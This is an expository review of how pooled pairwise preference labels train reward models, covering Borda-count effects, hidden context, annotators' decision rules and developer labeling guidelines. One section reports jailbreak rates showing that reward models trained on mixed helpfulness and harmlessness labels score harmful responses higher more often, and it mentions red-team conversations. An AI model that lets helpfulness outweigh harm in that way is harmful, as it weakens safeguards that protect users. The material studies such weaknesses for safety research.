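Most annotators prefer X to Y, and most prefer X to Z. But Y has the highest Borda count, because everyone prefers it to Z while only 60% prefer X to Z. After training on equal numbers of labels for each pair, the model predicts that annotators will choose Y over X 58% of the time, when they actually choose X 60% of the time. If the developer removes Z from the data, the model ranks X first.

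Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors broad acceptability over strong support in a particular contest. That can be a sensible goal. A developer might well want Y to win, since it has five sources and is only ten words longer than X. But whether Y wins depends on how often Z appears. Language models tend to produce many variants of the same answer, and those variants can change the ranking even if nobody likes any of them.

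*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows the same kind of reversal in DPO. In its example, two groups of equal size disagree about which of two responses is better. Adding a third response that is neither group's favorite reverses DPO's ranking of the original two.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the example above, the 60% could put X first by claiming to prefer Z to Y. Y would then win only 40% of its comparisons with Z, and its average would fall from 70% to 40%.

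Developers sometimes collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win. The change would restore X to first place here. In the original 60/40 example, with enough votes per pair, the shorter output always wins, and the output with sources wins whenever the lengths are equal. The majority labels therefore match those of a single lexicographic annotator who puts brevity first and sources second. Majority voting discards the 40%'s labels in every comparison where the two rules conflict, and the score gaps again have no finite best size.

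### Strong preferences and weak ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate a further problem using the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The information only slightly annoys them and is very important to the low-income minority, but training that counts choices without weighing how much each one matters teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

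*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a numerical version. For 90% of people, one response is worth 1 and the other 0.5. The remaining 10% value the first response at −10, because it offends them, and the second at 0.5. The offensive response averages −0.1 and the alternative 0.5, but the offensive response has the higher Borda count, 0.53 to 0.47, so DPO ranks it higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking does match average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, and if that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. A normal distribution meets this condition.

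Rules generally don't meet this condition. In the 60/40 team, everyone values an output that is both short and sourced, but they disagree about one that is short and unsourced. The ranking may still be correct by luck. If each annotator's chosen feature is worth one point to them, the average values of the four outputs are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, in the same order as the Borda counts. If sources are instead worth three points to the people who want them, the average value of the long output with sources rises to 1.2, twice that of the short one without. The labels don't change, so the Borda counts still rank the short one higher.

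Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They acknowledge that ignoring the strength of preferences has one advantage, because a method that followed the strongest preferences could give a small group of extremists great influence.

### Pooling labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

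Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset to study the effect of hidden context in a language model. Annotators judged half of the dataset's comparisons by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on the whole dataset, without including which criterion applied to each comparison.

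They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the model scored a safe response and a harmful one, and the jailbreak rate is how often the harmful one scored higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model's scores matched annotators' judgments about which of two responses was more helpful.

| Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
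|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness, but it scored the harmful response higher about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. Enough helpfulness can outweigh the harm, as it can when a veto is learned as a fixed penalty.

The result shows that mixing criteria can weaken a safeguard, but it doesn't directly test the Borda theorem, because each pair in the dataset has a label for only one of the criteria and the model had to generalize from one half of the data to the other. A simpler simulation by the same researchers tests the theorem directly. Outputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the value of each is the number itself up to 0.8. Above 0.8, the value is either double the number or zero, with equal probability. The average value rises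 over the whole range, but the Borda count drops from about 0.9 to about 0.45 at 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

### Lukewarm coffee

If two groups want opposite things, pooling their preferences can produce something neither wants. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated two annotators comparing cups of coffee at different temperatures, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. A model trained on their pooled choices, without information about who made each one, learned to serve lukewarm coffee.

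The iced-coffee drinker prefers lukewarm coffee to hot, and the hot-coffee drinker prefers lukewarm to iced. Lukewarm coffee therefore gets votes from both, while their votes between iced and hot largely cancel out.

The researchers repeated the experiment with sentences. They trained one language model on short sentences (up to 20 tokens, or word pieces) and another on long ones (30 to 50 tokens), and used the two models as synthetic annotators. For each of 32,768 pairs of sentences, they picked one annotator at random to choose the better sentence. A third language model, trained on these choices, wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either annotator did.

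They also created a single annotator who likes short and long sentences but dislikes medium ones. Training on that annotator's choices produced both short and long sentences, as it should. The method could learn a preference for both extremes from one annotator, so the problem in the first case came from pooling two.

Averaging the two synthetic annotators' reported choice rates shows that the pooled labels contain only weak preferences between sentence lengths. Short beats medium 60% of the time, short beats long 53%, and medium beats long 57%. By contrast, the annotator who likes short sentences chose short over medium 95% of the time and short over long almost always.

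These annotators choose by a version of the Bradley-Terry formula, so they occasionally choose against their own taste. Strict rules would make the conflict sharper. Pooling different rules can still satisfy everyone, as in the 60/40 example, where the best output is both short and sourced. The result is a lukewarm compromise when satisfying one group means moving away from what the other wants.

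### Can the data reveal who follows which rule?

A developer might hope to sort the labels into groups after collecting them. With one anonymous label per comparison, this is often impossible.

*MoPLEx* (2026) gives an example with four responses and two equally large groups of annotators. In one version, one group ranks the responses A, B, C, D and the other ranks them B, A, D, C. In the second version, the groups' rankings are A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Both versions produce the same pairwise data, because in each the annotators split evenly between A and B and between C and D, and unanimously prefer both A and B to either C or D.

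The versions differ only in whether the same people choose A over B and C over D. That link would identify a rule. If A and C were the shorter responses in their pairs, the first version would contain a group that always picks the shorter response in a close contest, and the second would not. An anonymous dataset loses the link because it records each choice separately.

Even rankings of three responses don't distinguish the two versions. In *MoPLEx*'s synthetic experiments, attempts to recover three or four groups from pairwise comparisons did no better than random guessing.

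Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) conclude in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that binary comparisons can't in general identify types of annotators, but rankings of three can. The result for rankings doesn't contradict the *MoPLEx* example, because it relies on additional assumptions about how preferences depend on an output's features. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each annotator are also enough under similar structural conditions.

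Pairwise data are sometimes enough when annotators make errors. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies two groups that each choose by their own Bradley-Terry scores. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley-Terry Model* (2026), the data then determine both sets of scores in all but exceptional cases, if there are at least five items and the data cover every pair. The extra information comes from the exact frequency of each group's errors.

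Annotators who apply a rule without error supply no such information. Even with a fifth response that everyone ranks last, the two versions in the *MoPLEx* example remain indistinguishable. Dumoulin and colleagues separated their iced- and hot-coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on sentences.

### How much value can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst-case loss from pooling comparisons. They divide the average value of the best possible policy by the average value of the policy training produces. A ratio of 2 means the trained policy achieves half the best possible average value.

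As Halpern and colleagues state it, the result assumes that each annotator assigns every output a value between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same reliability β. With no penalty for drift, the worst-case ratio for standard reward learning grows at least as fast as β and at most as fast as β². When β is large, no method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a ratio much below β/2.

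More reliable annotators therefore weaken the guarantee, because their choices carry less information about how much they care. Suppose the annotators never err and choose between a short output without sources and a long one with them. Brevity is worth 0.01 to each of the 60%, and sources are worth 1 to each of the 40%. The short output wins the vote, but its average value is 0.006, while the long output's is 0.4. The ratio is about 67, and it grows without limit as the value of brevity approaches zero.

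When annotators apply a strict rule that reflects their real preferences, they correspond to the limit of infinite β, where the theorem gives no finite guarantee. The theorem does not cover annotators who use a shortcut, because their choices may not follow their own values.

### Error bounds from demonstrations

Much of the general theory of misspecification comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions. These results concern demonstrations, such as driving a car or playing a game, so developers need to check each result before applying it to comparisons.

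Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward. Their proof requires continuous actions, such as steering angles. They construct a person who almost matches the model but is unusually likely to take the exact actions that appear in the dataset. They consider this adversarial case unlikely in practice.

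Such a construction is impossible with a comparison, which has only two possible answers. A milder form of the problem remains when choices are nearly unanimous. Win rates of 99% and 99.9% are almost the same, but they correspond to score gaps of 4.6 and 6.9.

Hong and colleagues also prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most (2/c) times the average divergence between the person's behavior and the model, so the bound tightens as the model gets closer to the person's behavior. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that each choice becomes less probable at an accelerating rate as the parameters move away from the values that best explain it. The result also requires a unique best-fitting reward.

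A strict labeling rule violates both assumptions. If an annotator always picks the shorter output, changing the value of sources has no effect on the probability of the choice. And when labels never vary, no finite reward fits them best. Even ordinary Bradley-Terry comparisons violate the first assumption if there are several features, because a comparison between two outputs with equal sources gives no information about the weight on sources.

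Hong and colleagues found that small modeling errors did not produce large errors in the learned reward in experiments with simple grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander. This held for simulated biases and for one derived from real people's play. None of the experiments involved a labeling rule.

### Which models tolerate mistakes?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) examine how a person can depart from the assumed model without changing the conclusions that matter. They find that this depends on the model and on what the developer wants to preserve.

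If the developer only needs the learned reward to recommend the right actions, the Boltzmann model is fairly robust. It works whenever the person might take any action but is most likely to take the best one. If the reward must rank all possible policies correctly, the person must be Boltzmann-rational, and the model can be wrong only about β. A model that assumes the person always chooses perfectly tolerates no misspecification.

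An annotator who follows a rule isn't Boltzmann-rational at any β, so the guarantee for a full ranking doesn't apply. The weaker guarantee seems more likely to apply, at least when the rule picks the better output. Strict rules give some choices zero probability, but Skalse and Abate expect most reasonable algorithms to treat these choices as merely unlikely.

But the weaker guarantee doesn't hold for pooled comparisons. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose X really is best, Y second and Z last. The majority then chooses the better output in every pair, yet Bradley-Terry training ranks Y first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general.

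The difference comes from how flexible the models are. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner can find a reward that reproduces the observed behavior exactly. With demonstrations, every set of positive action probabilities has a reward that fits it. With comparisons, three scores must fit three pairwise win rates, but only two of the gaps between the scores can vary independently. No scores can reproduce win rates of 60%, 60% and 100%, so training finds scores that only approximate them.

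These theorems require the learned and true rewards to agree exactly about the best policies or the full ranking. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), characterizes how far behavior can depart from a model before the error exceeds a chosen threshold. Its analysis also concerns demonstrations.

### When a wrong model is worse than no data

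Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several systematic biases, including shortsightedness, excessive optimism and an illusion of control. A learner tried to infer these people's goals from their behavior in small random environments and in a driving task. When the learner assumed Boltzmann-rationality with β fixed at 10, its conclusions could be worse than its prior.

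In one grid world, a shortsighted person walks toward a nearby reward because a distant one lies beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one.

Annotators can mislead a reward model in a similar way. If they never check a calculation, their choices wrongly suggest that its accuracy has no value. But the simulated biases all affect planning over time, and an annotator comparing two finished outputs doesn't need to plan. The simulations therefore don't predict how much damage labeling rules do.

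Chan and colleagues found that an approximate model of the bias often helped a great deal. A learner that modeled the person as shortsighted, but with the wrong estimate of how far ahead they looked, usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality, even when its formula for shortsightedness was also wrong. When the learner had the correct model, some biased people revealed more about their goals than perfectly rational people did, because their behavior varied more with what they wanted.

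## Laboratory studies of people choosing by rule

Even a rough model of an annotator's habits can improve what a learner infers, but the developer first has to know those habits. Psychologists and market researchers have tested whether people choose by rule since the late 1960s, mostly with apartments, cameras, gambles and other options that can be described in a table of features. Their evidence comes partly from which option people pick and partly from what they look at or say while choosing.

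### Elimination by aspects

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people often choose by elimination. They consider one aspect, such as a price under $100, discard every option that lacks it, and repeat with other aspects until one option remains. The reference entry *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveler who drops all hotels with fewer than three stars, then narrows the list by distance from the beach, then by guest reviews.

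In Tversky's own model the order isn't fixed. The person picks each aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to come up. An aspect that both options share eliminates neither, so with two options only the differences matter:

P(A over B) = u(A only) / [u(A only) + u(B only)],

where u(A only) is the total importance of the aspects that A has and B lacks. If the options have nothing in common, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each option's score equal to the logarithm of its total importance. If they overlap, the formulas can disagree. Suppose accuracy has an importance of 3, brevity 2 and friendliness 1.

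| Comparison | Chance of choosing the first output |
|---|---|
| Accurate only, against brief only | 60% |
| Accurate only, against brief and friendly | 50% |
| Brief and friendly, against brief only | 100% |

No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three rows. The second row implies equal scores for the accurate output and the brief, friendly one. The first row implies that the accurate output scores 0.41 higher than the output that is only brief, so the brief, friendly output should also beat the only-brief one 60% of the time. But someone who chooses by elimination picks the brief, friendly output over the only-brief one every time, because the two differ only in friendliness.

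Tversky had already shown that people can choose in circles, as the annotator with a two-error threshold does. For *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he offered students pairs of gambles from a series in which the chance of winning rose slightly and the prize fell slightly at each step. Between neighboring gambles, students tended to take the bigger prize, since the chances looked almost the same. Between the gambles at the two ends, they tended to take the better chance. Tversky designed the gambles to produce this pattern, and from 18 students he selected eight who had shown signs of it in a trial session. The experiment therefore shows that some people consistently choose this way, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

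### Effort and accuracy

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), Payne, Bettman and Johnson asked why the same person weighs everything on one occasion and uses a shortcut on another. They argued that people balance the effort a rule takes against how good the resulting choices are, and later developed this answer in a book, *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993).

To measure effort, they broke each rule into elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and counted them. They then ran ten rules on thousands of randomly generated problems. They scored a rule's accuracy at 0% if it did no better than picking at random and at 100% if it did as well as full weighing.

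No shortcut did well in every setting. When one feature mattered much more than the others, a lexicographic rule reached 90% accuracy with about 40% of the effort of full weighing. When the features were closer in importance and some options were worse than another on every feature, adding up the values without weights reached 89% accuracy with about half the effort of full weighing.

The ranking of the rules changed when the researchers simulated a time limit by stopping each rule after 50 steps. In one type of problem, the accuracy of full weighing fell to about 20%, because it examined a few options thoroughly and was stopped before it reached the rest. Elimination by aspects fell only from 69% to 56% in average accuracy and was the best rule in three of the four types of problem.

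Payne and his coauthors then tested whether people adapt in the same way. Sixteen students at Duke University chose among sets of four gambles, each with four possible outcomes, knowing that they would play one of their choices for real money. The screen hid every probability and payoff behind a box that opened only while the cursor was on it. Software recorded which boxes each student opened, in what order and for how long. Students had unlimited time for half of the problems and 15 seconds for the other half.

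| Average per problem | No limit | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% |
| Search pattern | −0.22 | −0.28 |

The search pattern score runs from −1, for a student who always moves between options on the same feature, to +1, for one who always moves between features of the same option. Lexicographic rules and elimination by aspects go feature by feature, while full weighing goes option by option. The limit moved students slightly toward feature-by-feature search, but the shift narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

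The gambles had a much larger effect. The search pattern averaged −0.12 when the four outcomes had similar probabilities, and −0.37 when the probabilities were very unequal, so that one outcome mattered most. The two kinds of problem came up in random order, and students switched search patterns between them. The shortcuts also seem to have been sensible, because in rushed problems with very unequal probabilities, students who searched feature by feature tended to choose gambles with higher expected winnings.

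A second group of ten students, given a 25-second limit, opened fewer boxes and read them faster, but didn't change their search pattern. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and change their rule only if that isn't enough. Only 26 students took part in total, so this sequence is more a hypothesis than a finding.

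Payne found in 1976 that people simplify more when they have more options, and other researchers reported the same for more features. In experiments by Bröder, by Newell and Shanks, and by Rieskamp and Hoffrage, lexicographic rules predicted choices well when people were in a hurry, had to pay for each piece of information or had to recall it from memory. When information was free and people had time, models that weigh all the features usually predicted choices better in the same experiments.

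### How many people use a rule?

Market researchers usually can't observe how shoppers decide, so they fit competing models to the choices. In *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, Gilbride and Allenby (2004) fitted a two-stage model to people's choices of cameras. A shopper first rejects any camera that fails a personal standard, such as a maximum price, however good its other features are, and then weighs the remaining cameras against each other. Gilbride and Allenby estimated that 92% of respondents screened on at least one feature.

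That figure depends heavily on the details of the model. Wamhoff and Baumgartner (2021), in *A CBC-approach accounting to screening from both sides*, reanalyzed the same data, in which 302 people each made 12 choices among six cameras or none. Using a version of the model in which shoppers set minimum standards, they estimated that 72% screened on at least one attribute. They also fitted this model to data on two other products and compared its predictions with those of a plain weighted sum on two held-back choices per person.

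| Product | People | Share who screen | Held-back choices predicted, with screening | Weighted sum only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 302 | 72% | 45.6% | 44.2% |
| Printers | 121 | 68% | 58.5% | 56.3% |
| Smartphones | 148 | 82% | 62.0% | 58.2% |

Screening improves the predictions for all three products, but by only one to four percentage points. Wamhoff and Baumgartner also tried a model in which shoppers can reject a camera for having too much of something. It implied that 67% of respondents refused cameras that were too cheap, presumably because they took low prices as a sign of poor quality. Yet the simpler model, which doesn't include this behavior, predicted the held-back camera choices slightly better, at 45.6% against 45.2%. Choices alone may therefore not be enough to show whether two-thirds of the respondents followed a particular rule.

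A German experiment with skiing jackets, reported in 2009, had the opposite result. The 142 participants, many of them business students, ranked 18 jackets and separately rated each one from 0 to 100. The jackets differed in price, waterproofing and four extras such as an adjustable hood. The researchers fitted a weighted sum and a flexible lexicographic rule to each person's answers for 16 jackets, used each to predict comparisons involving the other two, and repeated this for all 153 ways of leaving two out.

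The weighted sum predicted better on average in both tasks, but the lexicographic rule predicted better for 35% of people when they ranked the jackets and for 25% when they rated them. The weighted sum's advantage was also smaller for rankings, as the researchers had expected, because seeing options side by side makes it easier to compare them one feature at a time. Annotators who compare two outputs on one screen also see their options side by side.

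Of the 50 people whose rankings the lexicographic model predicted better, only 16 also had ratings that it predicted better, and chance alone would have produced about 13. A person's apparent strategy in one task barely predicted their strategy in the other, although they judged the same jackets within about 20 minutes. The 35% is therefore not a count of people who habitually use rules.

Yee and colleagues had earlier found that a lexicographic model predicted how people ranked 32 smartphones with seven features better than weighted sums did. The larger number of phones may explain the difference, since it gave people more reason to simplify, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

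*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports the shopping experiments that most resemble preference labeling. Each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

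The researchers compared full weighing with six simplified methods or combinations of methods. Full weighing best described only 40% of participants. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. These estimates rest on many more choices per person than the camera data, though the analysis assumes that each person used one method throughout. People also seem to simplify even when they have only two options and no time limit. Because the results for homes and films differed so much, a percentage from one kind of choice may not apply to another.

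### Why a weighted sum predicts well anyway

A weighted sum can predict the choices of people who never weigh anything. Sufficiently unequal weights reproduce a lexicographic rule, and on ordinary pairs a large enough penalty can have the same effect as a veto.

Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, tested what happens to a compensatory model when people change how they choose. They had participants choose apartments from sets of different sizes, recorded what they said while choosing, and fitted logit models, which extend Bradley-Terry to any number of options, to the choices. As the sets grew, people used the attributes differently, and the fitted weights shifted as Johnson and Meyer had predicted for a compensatory model of a noncompensatory process. They had also expected the model's predictions to get worse in larger sets, but the data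 didn't support this.

A high rate of correct predictions is therefore weak evidence that people weigh everything. Weights that change with the number of options are better evidence that they don't. For example, a renter might trade rent against floor space when comparing two apartments, but start by dropping everything above $1,500 a month when there are twelve. The two sets of choices would imply different prices for an extra square meter, and neither would be the renter's fixed valuation of space. A developer who estimates weights from pairs and then uses them to pick the best of many outputs may have the same problem. To check, the developer could collect some labels as pairs and others as rankings of many outputs, then compare the weights.

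### Asking people how they chose

Researchers can also ask people how they chose. Psychologists have long doubted that people know how they make decisions, and the experiment with homes and films was mainly meant to test whether they do. After their 100 choices, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which simplifications they had used. Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the best-fitting model of each person's choices.

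People were good at reporting the weights. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes. People were less good at reporting the method. Between 35% and 47% correctly classified every simplification as one they had or hadn't used, compared with 17% expected by chance. Other participants, who saw only the choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, were worse at identifying both the weights and the method than the people who had made the choices.

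If annotators are similar to the participants, a developer could learn a lot by asking which qualities they based their labels on, and somewhat less by asking how they combined those qualities. But the participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, and an annotator asked without warning after a long day might remember less.

Asking people to think aloud while they choose avoids relying on their memory, but someone then has to interpret the transcripts. *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* describes a way to automate the interpretation. Participants talked through choices between a smaller amount of money soon and a larger amount later. Three language models then rated each transcript on whether the person had evaluated one option at a time or compared the options attribute by attribute. For example, a person who says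 "thirty dollars in a month is worth about twenty-five to me now" is evaluating an option, while one who says "ten dollars more, but a month's wait" is comparing attributes.

In the first experiment, participants chose freely, and the ratings reflected differences between people that also appeared in computational models fitted to the choices. In the second, participants followed instructions about how to decide, and the ratings reflected the resulting change in strategy. The second experiment is a stronger check because the experimenters knew which strategy each person was supposed to use.

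But the method doesn't separate rules from weighing. A person who says "ten dollars more, but a month's wait" may decide that ten dollars is worth the wait, which is a trade-off, or may always refuse to wait, which is a rule. To detect a veto, the language models would have to rate whether the person considered anything that might make up for the defect.

Talking might also change how people decide. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) compared people who solved the same problems aloud or silently. Those who talked took longer and solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for the silent group, but the same problems were hard for both groups. This suggests that talking doesn't greatly change how people solve problems with a correct answer. The study doesn't show whether people who have to explain a preference aloud shift toward reasons that are easy to put into words, which would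 make them look more rule-bound than they normally are.

Researchers can now collect think-aloud transcripts in large numbers. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* uses 44,038 of them, each paired with a choice between risky options. Researchers could apply the same approach to annotators comparing chatbot answers.

### Watching annotators read

The PreferRead dataset records how annotators read before they choose. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) collected three labels for each of 1,000 response pairs from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The 300 participants, recruited on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, each earned $3 for completing a short tutorial and labeling ten pairs. Their instructions were to read both responses carefully and decide which was more helpful.

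The screen blurred all the text except where the participant pointed the mouse. Software recorded every movement, and the researchers counted a word as read if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. Earlier studies had found that this kind of tracking resembles eye tracking reasonably well, but it slows people down, and some participants complained about this.

Annotators often decided without finishing both responses. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. They rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more and more toward the end, especially in rejected responses.

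In 54% of trials, annotators returned to the prompt or a response after leaving it. They re-read the response they would choose in 38% of trials and the other response in 25%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% finished on the response they chose, perhaps to confirm their decision. In 18% of trials, annotators went back and forth between the two responses.

An annotator who vetoes any response with a false statement can stop reading at the first one, and so would skip the end of a rejected response. An annotator with a lexicographic rule can stop once the most important feature decides between the responses.

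But an annotator who weighs everything may also stop early. If the first half of a response is very poor, a good ending might improve it but still leave it much worse than the alternative. Other annotators may have been bored. Re-reading could also produce part of the difference. The researchers added up reading over the whole trial, and annotators went back more often to the response they chose, which gave them a second chance to read words they had skipped.

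An experiment could distinguish annotators who veto from those who weigh by varying how serious an early defect is. An annotator who weighs should read further after a small mistake than after a dangerous one, and should sometimes forgive the small mistake if the rest is good. An annotator with a veto should stop at the same point and reject the response in both cases. PreferRead uses existing responses and does not include this comparison.

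Reading time doesn't show whether a passage counted for or against a response. In one example, a user asks for flavorings to mix into beef patties, and one response remarks that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. An annotator lingered on that phrase and then chose the response containing it.

The annotators also picked a reason for each choice, such as "more accurate" or "more concise," from a short list. Those reasons are too broad to identify a rule. An annotator could pick "more accurate" after weighing several errors against each other or after rejecting a response over a single wrong date.

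De Langis and colleagues found no sign that skipping text made labels less consistent. Pairs of annotators who agreed had read 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. But annotators can all agree on the wrong response if a dangerous instruction appears in the last sentence and everyone stops reading before it.

### From shoppers to annotators

A shopper in one of these experiments sees the features already listed, and each takes about the same effort to look up. An annotator has to find the features in a text, and some take far longer to check than others. If people do balance effort against accuracy, annotators should favor rules based on features that are easy to see. The gambling experiments can't test this because every box was equally easy to open.

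Annotators also typically compare two outputs or rank a handful, so they have less need than a camera shopper to eliminate options quickly. But a page of text has many more qualities than the nine attributes of a rental home, and people choosing between two homes often used just one attribute.

When shoppers refuse to pay more than $1,500 in rent, that limit is part of what they want, because they are choosing for themselves. Annotators choose on behalf of users, and their rules can come from a guideline or from a guess about what a reviewer expects. Neither source has a counterpart in the camera studies.

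Pay can create time pressure without a deadline. In *When time is money*, delay reduced what participants could gain from a choice, much as a slow annotator on piece rates earns less per hour. Participants generally adapted well, but under this pressure, those told to emphasize accuracy made choices with a lower expected payoff than those told to emphasize saving effort. Telling annotators to be careful may therefore not produce better labels if they earn more by working faster.

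Professional annotators also have far more practice than anyone in these experiments. The PreferRead participants labeled ten pairs each, and the Duke students made 40 choices. Even so, the students who at first did badly under the 15-second limit caught up with their untimed performance in the second half of the session. Practice may help people find a shortcut that works, and a professional could settle on one within a few days.

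The evidence is mixed on whether experts use simpler rules. In a 1987 experiment, professional auditors relied mainly on one piece of information, while students spread their attention more evenly. But in the skiing-jacket study, the weighted sum predicted the choices of 27 active ski instructors better than the lexicographic rule did, as it did for the other participants. The researchers suggested that the instructors cared enough about skiing to consider every feature. Annotators who label chatbot answers all day may have as much experience as the instructors but less interest in what they are judging.

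## What AI developers tell annotators to do

Annotators usually work from written instructions. These are the best evidence of which labeling rules come from the developer, but annotators may not have followed them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind described the labeling for their 2022 programs in detail, which makes the three useful to compare. All three developers wanted helpful, accurate and harmless chatbots, but they gave their annotators quite different tasks.

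### OpenAI's order of priorities

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's annotators to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and told them which to prioritize when these conflicted. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, annotators put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

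The evaluation instructions include an exception. Annotators should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless output, but they should prefer the more helpful one if it meets three conditions:

1. It is much more helpful than the other output.
2. It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task is not in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

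OpenAI told annotators that if two outputs were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, they should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell. For borderline cases, it suggested they ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. It ended by telling them to use their best judgment.

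In a high-stakes domain, truthfulness has close to lexicographic priority over helpfulness, because no amount of extra help makes up for a falsehood. In other domains, a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small error.

Outside high-stakes domains, the exception can also produce a cycle, like the earlier threshold of two errors. Suppose X has no mistakes, Y is much more helpful than X but has one small mistake, and Z is much more helpful than Y but has two. The exception favors Y over X and Z over Y. But if two mistakes are more than a slight difference, the rule favors X over Z. InstructGPT's annotators ranked all the outputs for a prompt together, and a ranking can't contain a cycle, so with outputs like these they would have had to break the rule for at least one pair.

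OpenAI avoided this problem in a separate evaluation of toxic language, where it applied the threshold to each output individually. If every output was a plausible continuation of the text, annotators were to prioritize differences in toxicity over differences in plausibility.

Before ranking, annotators gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice. OpenAI encouraged them to mark ties between outputs of similar quality, but dropped the ties before training the reward model. This removed direct evidence that some outputs deserved nearly equal scores.

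### Anthropic's reliance on intuition

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators chatted with a model and saw two responses at each turn. In ordinary conversations, they chose the more helpful and honest response. In "red-team" conversations, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response.

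The researchers largely let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They thought human feedback was most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize. They also hoped that a varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks.

Anthropic still gave annotators some firm guidance in its longer instructions. It warned them to be very careful not to reward false statements and to be suspicious of web links, because the model had no internet access and often made links up. In one example, the model quotes an exact flight price that it couldn't know. Anthropic called this a terrible response and told annotators never to reward this behavior.

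An annotator who took that literally would reject any response with a false statement. But the same instructions asked annotators to use their overall judgment, which might lead them to forgive a small error in an otherwise excellent answer.

In practice, annotators didn't apply the veto reliably, so the instructions alone don't show how they labeled. Bai and colleagues report that annotators often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, although a broken link is one of the easiest falsehoods to detect. The researchers hadn't expected much fact-checking.

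### DeepMind's separate rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web for evidence. The researchers divided good behavior into 23 short rules. For example, Sparrow should not make threats, pretend to have a body, or repeat itself unnecessarily.

For each conversation, an annotator saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether it had. In a separate task, annotators chose the best of several responses. The researchers trained one reward model to predict broken rules and others to predict preferences, then used both kinds to train Sparrow. When the researchers combined the scores, they decided how much helpfulness could make up for a broken rule, so annotators never had to.

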